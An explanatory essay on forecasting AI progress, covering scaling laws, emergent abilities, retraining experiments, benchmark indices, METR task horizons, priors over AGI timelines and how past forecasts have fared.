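AI companies choose when to train and release a model, but they have less control over what it can do. Some results of training are predictable from the model's size and data, but others surprise its developers. AI researchers can study this difference more directly than biologists or historians can in their own fields, because they can train the same small model hundreds of times.

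### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its average error is called the loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls smoothly as developers increase a model's size, its training text and the computation they spend on it. A scaling law is a formula fitted to this relationship. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained more than 400 models and arrived at this one:

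L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The loss can't fall below 1.69, because no model can predict language perfectly. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text.

Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model at the time, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993, so most of its avoidable error came from too little text. With roughly the same computation, DeepMind could train a model a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. Hoffmann and colleagues built that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice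 exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored about 67.5% and Gopher 60%.

The formula is less reliable for models much larger than Chinchilla. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a published graph, found that the formula fitted them poorly, and produced their own version. The two versions differ by only 0.04 in the loss they predict for Chinchilla itself. For a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which would need about 100 times the computation, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.814. In the newer version, the loss can't fall below 1.817, however large the model or the amount of text.

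Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. This kind of forecast covers how good a model of a known design will be once somebody pays to train it. To predict when such a model will exist, a forecaster must also predict when somebody will pay for it.

### From average error to particular abilities

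A model's low loss isn't enough to tell whether it can prove theorems or find bugs in a program. OpenAI did predict how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. But on a test called hindsight neglect, in which a model judges whether a bet that turned out badly was still sensible, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

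Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a model gets credit for a ten-digit answer only when every digit is right, its score can stay near zero and then rise sharply, even though its accuracy on each digit improves steadily.

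| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a test gives credit only for complete answers, a model that improves steadily on single digits will appear to learn arithmetic all at once. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most jumps became smooth when the scoring gave partial credit. A forecaster could therefore watch accuracy on single digits climb from 50% to 80% in small models and calculate that complete answers would soon follow. But this doesn't work for every ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) points out that, by Schaeffer's count, about 8% of the tests with the sharpest jumps remained abrupt.

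Later work has mostly made forecasting look harder. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that scores on particular tasks closely followed a simple scaling law only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise describes how averages improve smoothly, while performance on single tasks may improve, level off or get worse as models grow.

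Abilities are hard to predict from the loss partly because the loss is an average, which hides useful information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a neural network to predict a model's future scores from its errors on individual tokens, and across 66 tasks this does 44% better than the usual fitted curves. The link between loss and abilities also depends on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they trained on the same data, even when their size and design differ. Developers often change their data, so a curve fitted to last year's models can predict abilities wrongly even if the loss itself follows a law.

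### Training the same model again

A model's training starts from random parameter values and uses the text in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Retraining the model with only the seed changed is a real replay, much like founding a second population of bacteria from the same clone. The table gives the main results from two projects that did this, the one by Zhao and colleagues and *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025).

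| Test | Models | Number of runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard multiple-choice tests (*PolyPythias*) | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters | 10 per size, 50 in all | Similar accuracy at each size, apart from two unstable runs |
| Adding longer numbers than in training (Zhao) | Very small models of varying width and depth | 200 per size | At many sizes, runs either mostly succeeded or mostly failed |
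| MMLU after partial retraining (Zhao) | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | 80 per setting | In one setting the smaller model split into two groups and the larger did not |
| Turning statements into questions (Zhao) | 3 to 6 layers | 80 per setting | With 3 layers, scores clustered around 70%. With 6, most runs scored 100% and some 0% |

Van der Wal and colleagues found that training took much the same course whatever the random seed, except in two of the ten largest models, where the loss suddenly jumped. At every size, models began to give better than random answers after about 2 billion tokens. But on several of the harder tests no model did better than chance, so the stable scores there mean little.

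Models with similar scores also gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and models with different seeds ended at about 0.5. If models choose each of four options equally often, an agreement of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to about 62% of questions. A forecaster could predict such a model's score well without being able to predict which questions it would get right.

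Zhao and colleagues found that whether a model acquired an ability at all could depend on luck. They trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, but the share of runs that succeeded rose more gradually. In an invented example, this share is 20%, 50% and 80% at three successive sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size will see failure, failure and then success 32% of the time, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. Another 8% of the time, she will see success, failure and then success, and might conclude that going from the small size to the medium one makes models worse.

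Some real thresholds remained. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide Zhao and colleagues made them, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But success first became possible at a smaller size than the one at which it became usual. Giving partial credit didn't remove the groups either, so the scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues had criticised did not fully explain them.

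For the MMLU test, Zhao and colleagues took a finished model, replaced its last layers with random values and trained it further on a mixture of news and exam questions, so the replay starts late in the model's history. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored almost nothing because they didn't answer in the right format. At 10%, they split into a group that still failed and one that did at least as well as guessing. Above 20%, they all reached about that level or better. The larger model reached that level in every run at 10%. More relevant data or a larger model could therefore make a result that depended on luck nearly certain.

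The grammar test is more like a choice between two end states. To turn a statement into a question in English, a speaker moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is not always the first auxiliary in the sentence. The training examples fitted both this rule and the incorrect rule of moving the first auxiliary. Most of the six-layer models learned the correct rule, but some, by chance, learned the incorrect one, applied it consistently and scored zero. They were not weaker models, since they had learned a systematic rule and the three-layer models had not.

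The two projects are compatible because they mostly measured different things. An average over many abilities can be stable even if each ability depends on luck. If a model has an independent 50% chance of learning each of 100 skills, it will usually learn between 40 and 60 of them, but two such models will have only about 25 in common. Zhao and colleagues found that loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster while MMLU results split into groups. Clear groups also appear only near the model size at which a skill becomes learnable, and ten runs can miss them. If each run has a 10% chance of behaving differently, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten will.

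*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports this explanation with models from the same Pythia family, in the same five sizes and with ten seeds per size. It finds that particular abilities appear suddenly and at random points in training, when a model learns which earlier words to use for a task. Training can therefore be steady overall even though the timing of particular abilities depends on chance.

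These replays give forecasters good reason to expect that a learnable ability will arrive as models grow, but less reason to be confident about the exact size at which it will appear or which of several abilities a particular model will acquire first. The replays are also all small. The largest set that van der Wal and colleagues mention is ten models of 7 billion parameters, and no company would train its most expensive model 80 times to see how the results vary.

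### Whether different models become alike

A new seed changes only chance events within one design, so researchers test whether the design matters by comparing models that differ in structure, data or purpose. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that as such models improve, their internal representations (the lists of numbers that encode an image or a piece of text) converge on a shared statistical model of the world. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

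In their best-known test, Huh and colleagues gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. For each item, they found the ten others that each model encoded most similarly, then counted how many of those ten a language model and a vision model shared. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared items out of ten, compared with roughly 0.1 out of ten by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether that was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with much left to explain.

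In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger models get higher similarity scores partly because of their size alone. To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that they no longer matched and used the similarity that remained as a baseline. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. The same items were still close neighbours in different models, but the distances between them differed.

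The correction is disputed. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the best match, and larger models usually have more layers. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that applying the correction to this best match can itself remove signs of overall convergence, so they consider the question still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the competing measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

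Others accept that models' representations are converging but disagree about what this means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, since models could also share accidental correlations.

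Shared ancestry weakens this evidence, as it did with birds and mammals. Most of these models learned from overlapping parts of the internet, and many use the same basic design. Comparing image models with text models avoids some of this problem, but people took the pictures, wrote the captions and chose what was worth recording. The results so far are modest evidence that a future model will group many things much as present models do, but they don't help to predict what it will be able to do or when.

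### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available computers and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them too slowly. The methods became practical on a large scale only when researchers turned to graphics chips developed for video games, which do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team reported doing the same work with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

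If Hooker is right, the present form of AI depends partly on the market for computer games. Other ideas may have failed only because nobody made chips that suited them, and the more money companies put into chips for neural networks, the harder it becomes for a different approach to compete. The same kind of feedback kept typists on QWERTY. But we don't know whether the alternatives would have worked as well, because nobody has tried them on suitable hardware at a comparable scale.

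Researchers have measured how much some designs mattered. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer can process all the tokens in a passage at once during training, which suits graphics chips, while the earlier LSTM networks had to process them in order. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could account for a factor of about 7,000, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so it would have looked small to anyone testing small models.

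On that evidence, AI would have reached the abilities of today's models much later without the transformer or something like it. But other designs can come close. Mamba, a language model by Albert Gu and Tri Dao (2023), processes text differently, and at about 3 billion parameters it matched transformers twice its size. Gu and Dao could learn from the transformer, so Mamba was not an independent invention. In image recognition, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) found that convolutional networks, an older design, performed about as well as transformers when both used similar amounts of computation. The choice of design therefore seems to affect when AI gains an ability most where one design scales much better than the others, and to affect mainly the form AI takes where several scale about equally well.

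### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Forecasters can also track the best results anyone achieves, regardless of a model's design. No single test stays useful long enough for this, because models usually reach the top of a benchmark (a standard test) within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Its Capabilities Index combines more than three dozen benchmarks into one scale. The index gives each model a capability level and each benchmark a difficulty level, and a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the two. Forecasters can then compare two models that never took the same test through other models that share tests with each. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

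In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, while the best score among non-reasoning models has risen by 6. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 the next August. A straight line through those two points gives 162.4 for 9 June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that day, and it scored 162.5. The match is this close partly by luck, since the Fable score is uncertain by about three points either way.

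The same method would have failed badly a year earlier. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024. A line through those points gives about 136 for June 2026, some 27 points too low. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). Extrapolating the trend worked well as long as the way of making progress stayed the same, but it could not predict when that would change.

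The index also shows that the level of the best systems depends little on any one company. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3, a level that OpenAI had first passed in March. But a world without OpenAI might have been more than four months behind, because Moonshot, like GPT-4's earlier rivals, was not working independently.

### METR's task horizons

An index point has no meaning outside the index, so many forecasters prefer a measure in units of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimates this by giving models more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve to their successes and failures. The horizon is much shorter when the required success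 rate is higher. Claude Mythos Preview, released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of about four hours.

METR first estimated in 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The new doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The table shows what each rate implies for a task of one working month, about 167 hours, if the horizon starts at 16 hours.

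| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to go from 16 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 24 months |
| 131 days | 7-fold | 15 months |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 14 months |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 10 months |

The choice of starting year therefore moves the predicted date by more than a year. A doubling time of around four months fits Epoch's index best. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, a five-point rise takes 4.3 months. The index and the horizon are not fully independent, since they cover many of the same models and both rely on tasks that a computer can mark.

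Errors in the human times matter less than one might expect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reworked the analysis to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which at four months per doubling would shift a predicted date by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it did, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and the doubling time would be wrong.

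The best models have also become too capable for the tasks used to measure them. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it used in early 2026, because the set had too few tasks that long. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

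Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and programming. AI systems should therefore tend to become good at these tasks before ones like choosing a good research question, where success is hard to define or takes months to confirm. A better way of rewarding judgment could weaken this tendency.

### Benchmarks and real work

Naam's main objection is that horizons on benchmarks greatly exceed horizons on real work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research, he estimates that their systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam acknowledges that some of this gap arises because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows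 the project might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the benchmark horizons three or four times longer.

He also argues that real abilities are growing much more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks. Whether they are depends on how reliably an AI must complete a task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks the company's agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. A rough curve through each month's two figures suggests that the agents could complete tasks of about 50 minutes half the time in March, and tasks of a little over two hours in October. That length doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. On the same curves, the length of task they could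 complete 80% of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

Two points are too few to draw a curve with confidence, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range they cover. But the pattern is plausible, because agents have begun to succeed at many long tasks while still failing at a fair number of short ones. OpenAI's figures for different kinds of work also fit this pattern. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The trend is more useful for predicting when AI will occasionally do a day's research than for predicting when a company can rely on it to do that work.

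Any forecast from a constant doubling time also assumes that the causes of progress will stay the same, but they may be changing. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

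According to the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two explanations imply different dates for future abilities. If AI is the main cause, better models should shorten the doubling time further, and a straight extrapolation will give dates that are too late. Progress should slow if spending is the main cause and companies can no longer increase their budgets as quickly.

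## Using this evidence in forecasts

Forecasters can use trends in computation, benchmark scores and task lengths to predict the date of transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) only if present methods can produce it. Developers may still need an idea as important as the neural network, and nobody can predict from these trends when that idea will arrive. Forecasters therefore have to divide their probability between the hypothesis that present methods suffice, given more computation and ordinary improvements, and the hypothesis that an essential ingredient is missing.

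Researchers are divided too. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 103 researchers in October. Of these, 52% thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs a fundamental discovery, 19% thought present methods were enough and 26% thought they might be. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The poll was small, and its results are not quite consistent, since more respondents said AGI already exists (22%) than said present methods were enough.

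### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster begins with a 20% probability that present methods suffice, or odds of 0.25 to 1. She then learns that crows, parrots and octopuses evolved complex cognition separately from apes.

She first asks what this shows about evolution. Suppose she would have a 90% chance of finding such animals if complex cognition evolves easily, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The animals then triple the odds that it evolves easily. But ease of evolution is only loosely connected with ease of engineering. She thinks complex cognition has a 60% chance of being easy to evolve if present methods suffice, and a 40% chance if an ingredient is missing. The probability of finding clever animals is then:

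- 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 if present methods suffice
- 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54 if an ingredient is missing

The ratio of the two is 1.22, so evidence that tripled the odds of easy evolution raises the odds that present methods suffice by only 22%. Next she considers what AI systems can already do, which she judges eight times as likely if present methods suffice as if an ingredient is missing. To get a forecast, she gives transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 if present methods suffice and 15% if an ingredient is missing.

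| Evidence she uses | Odds that present methods suffice | Probability that they suffice | Chance of transformative AI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 20% | 28% |
| Clever animals only | 0.31 | 23% | 30% |
| AI performance only | 2.0 | 67% | 58% |
| Both | 2.4 | 71% | 61% |

The loose connection between evolution and engineering also limits how much the dispute over how to treat our own existence as evidence can affect AI forecasts. SIA can favor easy evolution by an enormous factor, so someone who follows it may become practically certain that intelligence evolves easily. With these numbers, even certainty multiplies the odds that present methods suffice by at most 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which raises a probability of 20% to 27%.

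Real forecasters disagree mostly about the factor of eight. A sceptic may think that systems trained on human text would do well on tests even if they lacked something essential, and so use a factor of two. She would end with a 38% probability that present methods suffice and a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2040.

Direct evidence can make the animal evidence nearly redundant, either by being much stronger or by overlapping with it. If AI performance became so good that it was 200 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, she would be 98.0% sure without the animal evidence and 98.4% sure with it. To see how overlap matters, suppose the animal evidence mattered to her only because it suggested that networks of simple units become more capable as they grow. Engineers have since watched this happen in machines, so if she still multiplied her odds by 1.22, she would be counting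 the same fact twice.

Animal evidence is still useful for forecasting abilities that machines have barely shown, such as learning from few examples. Young animals need far fewer examples than a language model does, and this is true of species with very differently wired brains, such as crows and octopuses. This is some reason to think that efficient learning doesn't depend on one peculiar design. The evidence would matter more if AI progress stalled, because researchers would then have to judge whether designs that learn efficiently are common or rare.

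### Trends and discoveries

A forecaster who thinks present methods suffice can extend a trend to the point where she expects transformative AI, and she will put most of her probability on the years around it. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model uses scaling laws to estimate how much computation is needed, then extrapolates the growth of computation. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that the model's default inputs give a median of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance by 2050, but that these inputs don't represent the considered view of Epoch's staff.

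If an ingredient is missing, there is no such point, and the forecaster must estimate how long people take to make a discovery of unknown difficulty. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, starts with Laplace's rule of succession. The rule treats each year of research as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for that chance. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2).

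Researchers founded the field of AI at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2020 they had gone 64 years without building AGI, and the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of failing for another sixteen years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. This simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Laplace's rule would also have given the founders a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurd. Davidson replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, based on how often serious fields have succeeded in building ambitious technologies. If that probability is 1/300, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failed years is 1/(300 + *n*), and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 4%. He also tries defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in research effort or computation, which gives higher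 figures because both were growing fast. His central estimate is 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and only 20% by 2100.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post explaining the method, objects that there is no clear first trial, let alone a sensible probability for it. He is right that nobody can observe that probability, and Davidson finds that it affects the answer more than any other input. The method is still useful for working out how much past failure should count. Sixty-four years of failure lower an annual chance of 1/300 to 1/364, a fall of less than a fifth. Davidson concludes that anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must have expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

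A year without success affects the two kinds of forecast very differently. Suppose AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2031, and a forecaster gives equal weight to two views. One is a trend forecast that gives AGI a 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% chance of arriving in each of the years from 2031 to 2035, respectively. The other is Davidson's simplest version, which by then gives a chance of 1/375 a year and puts half its probability more than 370 years away.

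| Year, if AGI hasn't arrived earlier | Chance in that year on the trend forecast | Weight on the trend forecast | Combined chance in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 2032 | 22% | 47% | 11% |
| 2033 | 57% | 41% | 24% |
| 2034 | 67% | 23% | 16% |
| 2035 | 100% | 9% | 9% |
| 2036 | None left | 0% | 0.3% |

The discovery forecast hardly changes from year to year. Under the trend forecast, each failure makes success in the following year more likely, because the remaining probability is spread over fewer years. But each failure also makes the trend forecast less credible, and from 2034 this second effect is stronger. A real trend forecast would have longer tails, so its credibility would fall more slowly.

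If AGI does not appear in 2027, that would not be evidence against this trend forecast, which gave it no chance of arriving that year. Users can test the forecast sooner by checking whether benchmark scores and task lengths stay on the predicted line. The discovery forecast can't be checked this way. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) listed the discovery forecast's high near-term probabilities as a weakness, since the forecast ignored how far AI systems then were from AGI. Those probabilities now look too low because of the same omission.

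### The record so far

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In a separate survey around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, predicted that year's AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes.

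| Question | Asked | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 2022 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Price per kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 | 2022 | $4.50 (superforecasters), $3.50 (experts) | $7.50 |
| Best 2025 score on Cybench (hacking contests) | About January 2025 | 62% | 82% |
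| Best 2025 score on SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | About January 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best 2025 score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | About January 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | About January 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About January 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |

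Forecasters in the tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. On four AI benchmarks, experts gave the results that occurred an average probability of 25%, and superforecasters gave them 10%. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Even the group's median, which was much more accurate than most individuals, did no better than the trend formula. This is a good argument for starting from a trend when there is one, though many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favours both formulas.

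Respondents to the 2025 survey were unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. They predicted benchmark scores well but underestimated revenue by almost half. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would judge within the year that its models could help novices make biological or chemical weapons, which it did. *2025 in AI predictions* records bolder predictions that failed. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year.

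*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted a top SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by the middle of the year, but the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion four months later than predicted. But its yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, and the race between the leading companies was closer than predicted.

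The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The graders first combined the predictions within each category, because seven of the fifteen were about computing power. If they had weighted every prediction equally, the pace would have been 75% (the mean) or 84% (the median). They were also grading their own predictions, although they published the individual scores. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, had made another set of predictions in 2021, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists errors in both directions. AI mastered the negotiation game Diplomacy about three years sooner than he predicted, but the wave of AI propaganda he expected never came.

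In more recent tests, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its standing panel, conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey asked how long a software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best figure at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which it has since revised to about four hours, above both medians. One forecaster's cautious prediction for 2026 was that AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several systems got a perfect score in July.

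### Forecasts that nobody can grade yet

Predictions of AGI can't be checked against an outcome yet, so we can only track how they change. AI Impacts, a research group, asks researchers who publish at leading conferences when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the combined answers from each round of the survey.

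| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2042 |

Each year without success should, if anything, push such a date slightly later, but it moved 19 years closer in eight years, so the earlier respondents had probably expected too little progress. Public forecasts on the website Metaculus moved even further. In 2020, the median date for its "first general AI system" was around 2070. By 2025, it was in the early 2030s, even though the definition requires a system that can assemble a model car as well as pass written tests.

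The researchers' answers also depend heavily on the wording. In its latest survey, AI Impacts asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and one of them must be a very poor measure of what the respondents believe. The researchers who run the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

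The sample and the calculation also have problems. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers for the 2023 round. In the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 answers. It thinks researchers at the leading companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that choosing which curve to fit to each answer and how to combine the curves requires judgment.

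The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before then. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

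Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their next large revision in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all judged that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. By this they mean an AI that a company would rather have on its own than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the forecast should move earlier but puts the chance of arrival in 2027 below 50%. Forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something, but plans shouldn't depend on the exact year when the forecast can move by a year or more in three months.

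### Why forecasters who see the same trends disagree

Some forecasts seem to disagree only because they predict different things. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition requires a commercial system that beats nine in ten professionals on nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A superhuman AI researcher could exist years before any system met that definition.

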